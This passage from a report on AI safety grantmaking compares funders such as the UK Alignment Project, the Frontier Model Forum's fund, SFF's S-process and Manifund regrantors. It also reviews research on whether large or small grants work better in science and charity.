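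OpenAI received some benefits from its gift. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names the company in its headline and quotes one of its vice presidents. Under the government's terms, grantees keep their intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a licence that it can pass on to others, which could include its backers. The gift also strengthens OpenAI's relationship with AISI, which relies on developers to give its staff priority access to leading models.

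Companies can also influence a fund through advice. UK AISI names seven experts who guide the project's direction and research focus. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, although Google is not a backer. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, one of the 60 grantees. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards and give advisers no role in scoring applications, so Bengio's tie to LawZero does not show favouritism.

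In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round that summer. Later that year, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Under the rules, rejected applicants had been invited to revise their proposals and reapply, but there was no further round to enter.

### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with money from its founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. To keep the companies at a distance, it had an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administer the fund. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the committee advising Meridian would include experts from AI companies as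 well as independent experts and people with grant-making experience, so the separation was incomplete from the beginning.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in 2024 and opened new calls that November. Under its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, university laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and some companies could apply for up to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised not to disqualify proposals for criticising them. But the call listed suitable subjects, such as testing whether a model can help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen, and required every project to concern frontier models or related tools. A critic of OpenAI could therefore win a grant to test its models, but not to study whether the company should build them.

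Applications for the biosecurity call closed in January 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund directly. That December the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, including the evaluator Apollo Research. They were chosen from over 100 proposals and had received more than $5 million in total. The announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not explain whether Meridian or the Forum made the final selection.

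The Frontier Model Forum has not announced that its AI Safety Fund will close. According to its current *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum is reserving the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. Manifund has the impression that the fund is winding down, partly because no new grantees or other news had appeared in 2026 by 1 November. If the Forum makes more grants, it will choose them itself, as an industry body. The Alignment Project is better protected, because AISI is a public body with its own budget and does not need the companies' contributions to survive.

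### What outsiders and rejected applicants learn

| Funder | What it publishes about its grants | What a rejected applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Databases of many grants, and pages on some of them | Its description of the process mentions no feedback |
| Longview Philanthropy | The number of groups its Frontier AI Fund supported; the full report goes to prospective donors of over $100,000 | Its description of the process mentions no feedback |
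| Astralis | Some grantees' names, but no totals on its website | It takes no unsolicited requests |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Grants made through Manifund's public platform | It has no formal application |
| Alignment Project | A full list of awards | No individual feedback, except for advice to shortlisted applicants |
| Forum's AI Safety Fund | Grantees and project titles | The 2024 biosecurity call mentions no feedback |

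The Alignment Project publishes the most about how it selects grants, but it rejected around 700 applicants at the first stage without explaining why. Writing comments for all of them would have taken a lot of staff time, but without comments, applicants cannot tell whether their idea was weak or good but badly explained. At Coefficient, an organisation may not know it was turned down, because an investigator can lose interest after a conversation that was never described as an application.

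### The case for and against specialist staff

Coefficient argues that its in-house experts can judge where extra money would do the most good because they assess hundreds of opportunities a year. Someone who has followed several organisations for years knows which ones kept to their plans, and can notice during a grant when a project is in trouble. The method also saves applicants time, since Coefficient asks for detailed information only when a grant has a good chance of going ahead.

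The main objection is that very few people choose the grants. Manifund counts 43 employees on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. With about $1 billion expected for 2026, each handles about $23 million on average, and Zhang's fund expects to give $40 million with a staff of roughly one. If these people share a blind spot, a whole line of research can go unfunded. This method is partly responsible for the shortage of grantmakers that Luke Muehlhauser complains about in AI safety, because every large grant needs weeks of a specialist's attention. Other funders share the work among panels of evaluators or regrantors.

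Critics can also object that funders who look for grantees themselves tend to find people they already know about. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but does not answer most of them, according to Manifund. Funders cannot measure this bias from their own records, which include only the people somebody considered.

Coefficient's open calls and Longview's occasional requests for proposals partly address this objection, since people can apply without knowing the staff. Longview also gives donors the best case against each grant, which may expose a mistake its staff have missed. But the funder still chooses the subjects of an open call, and the same staff usually judge the applications. Coefficient's teams also have limited time for applicants they don't know, and Coefficient warns that it may close Project Tailwind if too many people apply.

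The Alignment Project offers some evidence of what a wider search can find. It began with about £15 million, and when OpenAI and others contributed more, it already had reviewed proposals ready to fund. Its open call had therefore found more projects that reviewers considered good than the original budget could support. It is less certain how many of these a specialist would have missed, since established researchers also apply to open calls. Comparing the 60 awards with earlier grants by Coefficient and Longview would help to answer that question.

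## How the S-process and regranting combine many judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits part-time evaluators for each grant round, whereas Coefficient employs specialists. The fund uses software to combine the evaluators' judgements, a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the fund, its original donor, Jaan Tallinn, developed the method with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Habryka has since launched Lightcone Commons, which offers a similar method to a wider group of donors. Regrantors decide alone, without such software.

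### The S-process step by step

The fund and its donors choose the evaluators, whom the fund calls "recommenders". The main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each had twelve recommenders, with six on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with AI and concentrated power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. Recommenders on any track could support any eligible application.

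The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that evaluators give the software a curve for each application, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. The evaluators discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves as they go. Meanwhile, the donor draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that evaluator direct the next dollar.

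The software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step it picks the evaluator whom the donor currently values most, and gives a small sum to the application that this evaluator currently values most. Both values fall before the next step. An evaluator's share goes to her next choice if a colleague has already given her favourite project enough money.

The donor makes the final decision and can adjust the amounts or make grants that the process did not recommend. The published tables show only the final amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how often he overruled the evaluators.

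### Separate budgets and averaged opinions

A small example shows why the fund does not simply average its evaluators' opinions. Suppose three evaluators control $200,000 each and can fund two projects, X and Y. The first evaluator values X's first dollar at 10 and Y's at 6. The other two see no value in X and value Y's first dollar at 6. Each positive value falls linearly to zero as the project's funding reaches $1 million.

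The first evaluator spends her whole budget on X, where even her last dollar is worth 8. The other two spend theirs on Y. X therefore gets $200,000 and Y gets $400,000.

Now suppose a committee averages the three curves and spends the same $600,000 as a single budget. X's first dollar is worth only 10/3, or 3.33, on the averaged curve, while Y's is still worth 6. The committee gets the most value when the last dollar is worth the same in both projects. If x and y are the amounts in millions of dollars:

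(10/3)(1 − x) = 6(1 − y), where x + y = 0.6

The solution is x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, so X gets only $100,000.

The S-process gives the first result if the donor draws the same curve for all three evaluators, because they then direct equal amounts. In a real round, the donor can trust some evaluators more than others, and those he trusts more direct a larger share.

Separate budgets also give evaluators less reason to exaggerate. If the first evaluator tripled her value for X to 30, the committee would give X $475,000, but X would still get $200,000 with separate budgets.

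An unpopular project therefore needs only one enthusiast, though it can get only as much as that enthusiast controls. The fund intends this. The drawback is that an evaluator who thinks a project is harmful has little more power to stop it than one who thinks it is useless. She can try to change the enthusiast's mind, appeal to the donor or publicly dissociate herself from the recommendation. In 2025 at least two evaluators publicly opposed a recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, but it stood.

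Since 2024 the fund has also given some weight to the average opinion. It adds a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the mean of all the evaluators' curves, weighted to give each evaluator equal influence. It accounted for 9% of the recommended money in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000 but none of the $1.0 million for PIBBSS, a research organisation whose support came almost entirely from the Freedom Track. The Freedom Track may already have met PIBBSS's needs, so this doesn't show that most evaluators disliked it.

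Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, 30 had money from only one track and none from the simulated evaluator. Each track has several members, so these projects may have had more than one supporter, but many would probably have received less from a committee that averaged its members' opinions.

### How much time evaluators have

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes serving as an evaluator in three rounds. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could fully support. In 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

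The fund's rules require evaluators to skim every application with guaranteed eligibility, but not to assess each one fully. Coefficient's investigators, by contrast, study each grant in detail. An evaluator in a hurry will probably find it easier to support people whose work she already knows, so having twelve judges may help unknown applicants less than one would expect.

Mowshowitz also gave low priority to training programmes in 2025, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. Dividing the work like this makes sense if the others do favour them. MATS, which trains researchers, received $289,000 that year, all from the Main Track, while he sat on the Freedom Track. But if several evaluators made the same assumption about one another, a good programme could go unfunded without anyone judging it weak.

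### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for an organisation about to run out of money. The fund's speculation grants are faster, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Speculators, who approve these grants, have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses them, and some remain anonymous. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million at the start to $16 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and about $20 million in 2026, according to Manifund.

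A speculation grant is an advance on the main round. If the evaluators later recommend $300,000 for a group that has already received $50,000, the donor pays the remaining $250,000. If they recommend less than the group has already received, the group keeps the difference. The Center for AI Safety, for example, got about $434,000 from speculators in 2025, although the evaluators recommended only $289,000. Such overpayments came to $590,000 that year, less than 2% of the round.

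Speculators also control entry to the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees evaluation only for applications that have a grant approved by a speculator, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. Evaluators can add others but rarely do. As in the S-process, one speculator's support is enough. But the fund replenishes speculators' budgets when it settles their grants in a later round, so they have some reason to back projects they expect the evaluators to like.

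In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, which made up more than a quarter of that round and which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The recipient chooses the matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. The software rewarded applicants who accepted such terms. This encourages groups to depend less on Tallinn, but also favours those that already know other donors.

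### The 2026 round

The call for applications to the 2026 main round named only Tallinn as donor and set out his priorities, but Moskovitz later supplied nearly half of the money. The fund announced a total of $64.58 million on 30 September. By 15 October it had revised this to $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations.

| Track | Evaluators | Estimate for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 | Recommended in 2025 |
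|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10M to $20M | $13.49M | $14.97M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M to $4M | $31.22M | $13.99M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M to $4M | $8.02M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none | $10.40M | $3.58M |
| Total | 12 | $14M to $28M | $63.13M | $34.33M |

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round between 2019 and 2024 fell below the fund's estimate, and most exceeded it. Even so, the Freedom Track's total in 2026 was remarkable. Its three evaluators directed an average of over $10 million each, compared with about $2.2 million each for the six on the Main Track. The round therefore depended on fewer people than its list of twelve evaluators suggests.

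The large sum in 2026 may reflect the donors' particular trust in those three evaluators, or the evaluators may have found more projects they considered worth funding. It does not necessarily mean that the donors cared most about freedom, since evaluators in 2025 often supported applications from outside their own tracks, and only $1.11 million went to applications that targeted freedom alone.

The round also caused a dispute over who had the final say. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, had declined to arrange some grants that evaluators recommended. In an update on 9 September, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company explained that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion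 of AI. Manifund, which reported the update, does not say how many applications this affected.

The first of these reasons is narrow, and few donors would object to it. The second could cover much legitimate campaigning, since a harsh but accurate attack on an AI company may also inflame public discussion. The second reason also conflicts with the purpose of the S-process, which is to let one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that others dislike.

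Survival and Flourishing Corp also consulted a new panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company says that the panel has no power to decide and no formal role in the S-process, and that earlier company messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. Evaluators who read those messages had reason to think that other organisations could overrule them.

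The panel has its own conflict of interest. The company has named four members: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. The fund had recommended almost $2 million for the first three in 2025. Such organisations know the field well, but may be judging competitors for the same money.

In October the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent researcher, over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended sum. The fund had recommended $258,000 for his work the year before. Manifund's account does not identify the statements, so readers cannot tell from it whether they resembled the advocacy of violence that the company had ruled out or were merely offensive.

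The fund's rules had always allowed donors to reject a recommendation. The S-process protects an applicant from evaluators who dislike the work, but not from a donor or an administrator who objects to what the applicant says in public.

### Manifund's regrantors

Donors on Manifund can fund a posted project directly or leave the choice to a regrantor, and Manifund can complete a grant within days. In the first ten months of 2026 it moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of $42,000. The FTX Future Fund also used regranting before it collapsed in 2022.

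The Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, is a recent example. He aims to decide within about a week on grants that are mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. By late September 2026 the fund had given $140,000 in five grants. Applicants he turns down can still look for another regrantor, because their proposals stay public.

Regranting resembles the separate budgets in the example, but no software accounts for what others are about to fund. Two regrantors may both hold back because each expects the other to pay. Public proposals reduce this problem because everyone can see how much a project has raised. They also let outsiders point out mistakes, but some applicants will not want to describe sensitive research or a dispute with an employer on a public page.

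Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which used a panel of reviewers to distribute $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It had received 581 applications by July 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000. Most of the endorsed projects would have gone unfunded even with more reviewers, because the round had too little money.

### Lightcone Commons

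Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, keeps most features of the S-process but is meant to make applying and evaluating quicker. Donors can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance. They can follow the evaluators' advice and share the cost of a project with other interested donors. Invited people called direct grantors can also make immediate grants on their own judgement. The next round repays them from the first money it allocates to the same project, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculators.

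Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Large donors pay less, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid nothing. At the full rate, the evaluators' share of a $45 million round would be $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen people listed. Paying evaluators may give them more time to investigate, which Mowshowitz says he lacked. But a fee that rises with the size of the grants also gives them a financial reason to recommend more spending.

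Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone expected recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November it had not published a list of grants or a final total, only its expectation of about $45 million. But Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, said that day that the donors had decided to give it $275,000.

The sources of the money are also unclear. The tentative pledges in the launch announcement add up to about $24 million, even with Tallinn's conditional $10 million, so either some of those donors gave more or others joined. By November the website no longer listed two anonymous donors or most of the individual amounts, so outsiders could not tell who had supplied nearly half of the expected total.

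Lightcone Commons planned to close its second round in mid-December and hopes eventually to run one every month. Frequent rounds would help applicants who need money quickly, but would leave evaluators less time for each round unless the number of applications falls.

### Evaluators from the field they fund

Experienced people in AI safety can judge a technical proposal and know who has done good work before. They are also likely to know the applicants personally, work for one of them or need a grant themselves. In at least some past rounds of the S-process, evaluators declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the others could vote on whether to exclude them from a decision. The published tables do not show who stepped aside.

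Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, sat on the Main Track in 2025. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million that year, up from $54,000 in 2024. Only $46,000 of the 2025 amount came from the Main Track, and the rest from the Freedom Track. This split would fit a rule excluding Soares and Bourgon from decisions about MIRI, but such a rule would not stop them from impressing colleagues on other tracks.

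The increase is weak evidence of favouritism because the whole round grew by about 80%, some evaluators changed, and most of MIRI's money was available only if other donors matched it. A better test would compare the evaluators' curves for MIRI before and after their discussions. Evaluators may publish their own curves, but the fund does not require them to.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes a smaller case. Balsa, a policy organisation that Mowshowitz founded, received $33,000, all from the Freedom Track, where he was one of three evaluators. The other two may have made that decision without him, but one of them was anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether that person also had a tie to Balsa. Six of the twelve evaluators were anonymous in 2024, compared with three evaluators in 2025 and two in 2026, so such ties have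 become easier to check.

Some evaluators advise more than one fund. Soares, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have all evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and now evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Alexander announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2025.

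Some grantees are funders themselves. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $522,000 for Longview, $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $90,000 for Manifund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has since become a donor to Lightcone Commons. None of this is improper, but a group seeking several independent funders may find that they have funded one another.

Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to judge technical work. The funds could instead publish who recused themselves from each decision, and recruit more evaluators who do not expect to apply for grants, from universities or other fields. Neither step would address a donor's own conflicts, such as Tallinn's investments in AI companies, because the donor chooses how much to trust each evaluator and can change the final result.

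## Large and small grants: studies of science and charity funding

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided $63 million among 115 grants, while Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to one new organisation. An old question in science funding is whether a fixed sum achieves more as a few large grants or many small ones. Most of the good evidence concerns university researchers. The evidence on charities is more limited and relies heavily on what recipients say about themselves.

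### Four differences between grants

Large grants often last longer than small ones and come with fewer conditions, and a funder can afford fewer of them. Suppose a funder gives n recipients s dollars a year each for d years. Its budget B is then

B = n × s × d

With $12 million, a funder can pay twelve groups $500,000 a year for two years, or four groups $1 million a year for three years. If the four groups do better, the reason could be the larger grants, the extra year, or the funder's choice of the four best groups. This arithmetic leaves out conditions on how grants are spent, because removing them reduces the funder's control but doesn't require more money.

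The best way to separate these effects would be to assign different kinds of grants at random. Funders rarely do this, so researchers often compare applicants just above a funding line with those just below it. Which side an applicant falls on is largely a matter of luck, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the grant. But this method tests only whether a grant helps borderline applicants, not whether a grant twice the size would help more. Other studies compare the people a funder chose with similar people it didn't. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as past publications, but not for promise that only the selectors noticed.

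### Diminishing returns per researcher

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. They compared each researcher's funding over four years with the number of papers, the citations to those papers and two measures of highly cited work. They assumed that impact I depends on funding F as follows:

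I = aF^b

Suppose a researcher who receives funding x has an impact of ax^b. If a funder splits a budget F equally among n equally able researchers, their total impact is n × a(F/n)^b, which is n^(1−b) times the impact of one researcher with the whole budget. Splitting the budget therefore increases total impact if b is less than 1 and reduces it if b is greater than 1.

For the number of papers by ecologists, b was 0.39, so dividing one grant between two researchers would produce 53% more papers. For citations to chemists' work, b was 1.14, so dividing the grant would reduce citations by 9%. Most of the estimates were below 1, but none of the three for total citations differed statistically significantly from 1. The case for small grants is therefore stronger when the aim is more papers rather than more citations.

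Small grants also did well at producing outstanding work. One researcher's most-cited paper had on average 14% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a pair of randomly chosen researchers who each had half the money. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers, so a second researcher gave the funder another chance to find someone exceptional.

This study shows only a correlation. Its estimates overstate the benefit of extra money if the council gave more to researchers who were already better, but may understate it if the council gave more to people whose experiments were expensive. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants grew in the next four years did not, on average, publish more as a result. Because all 374 researchers had a grant, the study cannot show what happens to those who get nothing.

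The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the main arguments for concentrating money: a few scientists produce a large share of important work, past performance predicts future performance fairly well, and some research needs telescopes or supercomputers that no small grant could buy. Research groups may also have a minimum size, which *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* puts at about five to eight people. It reports no conclusive evidence that groups become more efficient as they grow beyond that.

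### Longer and freer grants

In 1980 reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, advised the biologist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between NIH project grants and appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit.

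HHMI appoints scientists for five years, typically renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. Scientists who are not renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a defined project, and are harder to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and looked at how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer subjects.

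They published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than any of their earlier work, which the study presents as a sign of greater risk-taking. But they also published 39% more papers overall, so the proportion of such papers hardly changed. The shift to newer subjects is better evidence that they took more risks.

The study is careful, but HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, and no adjustment can fully remove that advantage. HHMI appointments also differ from NIH grants in several ways, including length, freedom, quality of feedback and prestige. The results support the combination, but they cannot show how much a funder would gain from lengthening its grants alone.

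### Applicants on either side of the funding line

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the estimate measures the benefit of an NIH grant over the next best source of funding, which is smaller than the benefit of having funding at all.

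*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed young scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for a €250,000 grant. Over the next eight years, those who had narrowly won received more than twice as much money from other grants as those who had narrowly lost, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%), but the first grant produced no measurable improvement in their papers or citations.

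Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the next major grant, 40% compared with 59% of narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 44% of the winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with applications to six funders in Europe and North America. The advantage was much smaller, with 20% of narrow winners winning a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of narrow losers. A wider analysis of about 110,000 applications to these funders attributed the advantage mainly to winners applying again more often, rather than to reviewers favouring them.

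Studies of young medical researchers have produced similar results. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that a grant increased research income but made no overall difference to academic output, although women who won grants gained more citations than women who applied unsuccessfully. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the output of Russian grant winners.

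Such comparisons can easily mislead when they leave out some of the losers. This may explain an apparent exception, the finding in *Early-career setback and future career impact* that scientists who narrowly missed an early grant later produced more highly cited work than narrow winners. The comparison covered only losers who applied again, and the later six-funder study suggests that these were unusually good. Charity funders risk the same mistake if they judge small grants only by the organisations that survived on them.

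A borderline grant seems to produce little extra research when the applicant already has a university job and other funders to apply to. Extra money for a well-funded researcher also seems to produce little, so a lack of money probably wasn't what limited most of these scientists. These results do not show that funding more borderline applicants is better than giving more to the strongest ones.

### Disagreement among reviewers

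Reviewers can usually tell good applications from bad ones. In the Dutch data, higher-ranked applicants had better publication records both before and after the competition. Reviewers find it harder to choose among the good applications. Fortin and Currie cite an analysis of NIH applications in which reviewers' scores did not correlate strongly with later productivity.

If reviewers cannot reliably tell the best application from the tenth best, a funder has little reason to give the top applicant ten times as much money. Spreading the money also limits the damage when reviewers are wrong. Spreading it helps less if the projects are likely to fail for the same reason, for example because they all depend on one mistaken theory.

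### The cost of competing

Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite a large survey of leading American universities, which found that academics spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals. Their paper, *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, uses a mathematical model to examine how much research is lost to proposal writing. In the model, each scientist has an idea with a given scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time, but better ideas make them easier to write.

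With perfect reviewers, every winner has to write a proposal good enough to keep out the best of the losers. The weakest winner therefore puts in effort worth as much as the grant is worth to her, and winners with better ideas put in somewhat less. When the funder supports fewer people, the best of the losers has better ideas, so all the winners must work harder.

The table applies this to Gross and Bergstrom's example, in which ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1 and the best ones are rare. The last row adds a private reward of 0.25 for winning, such as promotion or prestige.

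| Per funded project | 45% of applicants funded | 15% of applicants funded |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Research lost if winning also helps careers | 0.58 | 0.85 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a more selective funder supports better research but wastes more of its applicants' time. If winning a grant also helps a researcher's career and 15% of applicants succeed, the time spent applying displaces slightly more research than the grants fund. The exact figures mean little because Gross and Bergstrom did not take their numbers from data. The finding that competitions become less efficient when very few applicants win holds more widely in the model.

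This favours many small grants, since a fixed budget can then support more of the applicants. But the model assumes one application per project. A group that needs five small grants to cover its budget may have to write five applications and five sets of reports, which could cancel the saving.

Funders can also reduce the waste by choosing at random among all proposals that meet a reasonable standard, which gives applicants less reason to perfect theirs. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used such lotteries for riskier research. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examines a German programme that drew lots before reviewers read the proposals, and estimates that this reduced the cost of competing.

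### MacKenzie Scott's large gifts to charities

Charities often say they want large grants without conditions, but many funders worry that sudden wealth will overwhelm the charities. The American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given over $19 billion in such grants since 2020. Most recipients did not apply, and they may spend the money on anything, at any time. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which does research for donors, studied the results in three yearly reports. Fortune (2022) reported that 277 charities answered the first survey, and nearly 90% of them had never received a larger unrestricted gift than Scott's.

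For the final report, *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 recipients in the summer of 2024. The median gift from MacKenzie Scott was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's previous annual budget. Nearly 90% of leaders said the gift had strengthened their organisation's long-term finances, and 81% reported no problems with it. Half found fundraising easier afterwards, and 13% found it harder. Only 7% said another funder had told them it was ending its support because of Scott's gift.

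Organisations that received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of the money by 2024. About 28% of all leaders expected some or a lot of difficulty paying for the work once the gift ran out.

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also used tax filings to compare recipients with charities of similar size, field and sources of income. Two years after the gift, recipients had increased their spending by nearly 50%, against about 25% for the comparison charities, and held twice as many months of reserves. Receiving so much money would almost automatically produce both differences. Scott's staff had also chosen charities with stable finances, good records and experienced leaders, which might have grown faster even without the gift.

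The evidence on what the charities achieved is even weaker, because their leaders judged their own success. More than half of those invited did not reply. The Center had received $10 million from Scott, but paid for the study with other donors' money.

Still, the survey is evidence that large gifts do not usually cause chaos. Even charities with budgets below $2.8 million did not report more problems than bigger ones. Evaluations of large unrestricted grants from the Ford Foundation and the Ballmer Group found similar results, although those grants had time limits, so the lack of a deadline probably does not explain why Scott's gifts were manageable. The study does not separate the effect of the gifts' size from the effect of the freedom to spend them, and a smaller unrestricted gift might have brought many of the same benefits.

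### What carries over to AI safety

The argument for backing several approaches applies to AI safety at least as well as to biology. AI safety specialists disagree about which research will work, so a funder is unlikely to know which of ten good proposals is the best. The effort of applying also matters, particularly for an organisation with four employees and no dedicated proposal writer. Several AI safety funders give applicants little or no feedback, and the Dutch finding that applicants who narrowly miss a grant stop applying is a reason to give more.

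The estimates of diminishing returns apply less well to new nonprofits. The Canadian researchers held university posts and used their grants for students, supplies and fieldwork. A new nonprofit has to pay all its salaries from grants, along with rent, accounting and sometimes a lot of computing. Half a grant may be too little to run an organisation, so splitting it could reduce output even if returns diminish once basic costs are covered. Small grants to individuals who already have an employer are more comparable to the Canadian ones.

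Scott's recipients also differed from most AI safety groups. They had a median of 50 staff and an annual budget of $7 million, and Scott's team looked for several years of results before giving. Their experience is a fair guide to what an established evaluator might do with a large grant, but not to what would happen if a funder gave $5 million to a three-person group with a plan but no track record.

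The effect of an NIH grant is small, probably because rejected applicants can find funding elsewhere. In AI safety, one foundation supplied more than two thirds of the money in Manifund's count for 2025, so rejection may more often end the work. A large grant may therefore do more good than the American figures suggest, and a wrong rejection may do more harm. When groups depend on one funder, a five-year grant protects a group from having to please that funder every year, but it also ties up money that could have supported a rival.

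Short time horizons make this choice harder. HHMI could wait many years to see whether a scientist's ideas succeeded. A funder who expects the most dangerous period in AI to come within three years will see less value in a five-year programme or an endowment, and more in money a group can spend immediately. But good people may not leave secure jobs for a one-year grant, so even this funder may have to promise two or three years' pay.

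Almost all the science studies measure success by papers and citations. These are imperfect measures of AI safety research and are of little use for judging a group that advises legislators or tests models confidentially. A highly cited paper may even increase the risks from AI if it helps companies build more powerful systems without making them safer. A funder could use these studies' methods but would need to measure different outcomes, such as whether a developer fixed the faults an evaluator found.

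AI safety funders could also produce better evidence themselves. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and 33 received money. If funders chose among the endorsed projects by lottery in a future round, they could later compare the winners with the losers to see what the grants had achieved. Doubling the grants of some randomly chosen winners would also test the effect of grant size, although with so few projects funders could detect only a large difference.

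## Large and small grants in AI safety: gains, losses and closures

Nobody has randomly assigned large and small grants to AI safety organisations, so the evidence is weaker than in studies of science funding. There are some extreme cases to compare, such as Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution and BlueDot Impact's more than a thousand grants, which average about $7,000. Several sources of funding have also disappeared since 2022, and what happened to their recipients gives some idea of the risks.

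### Coefficient's largest grants

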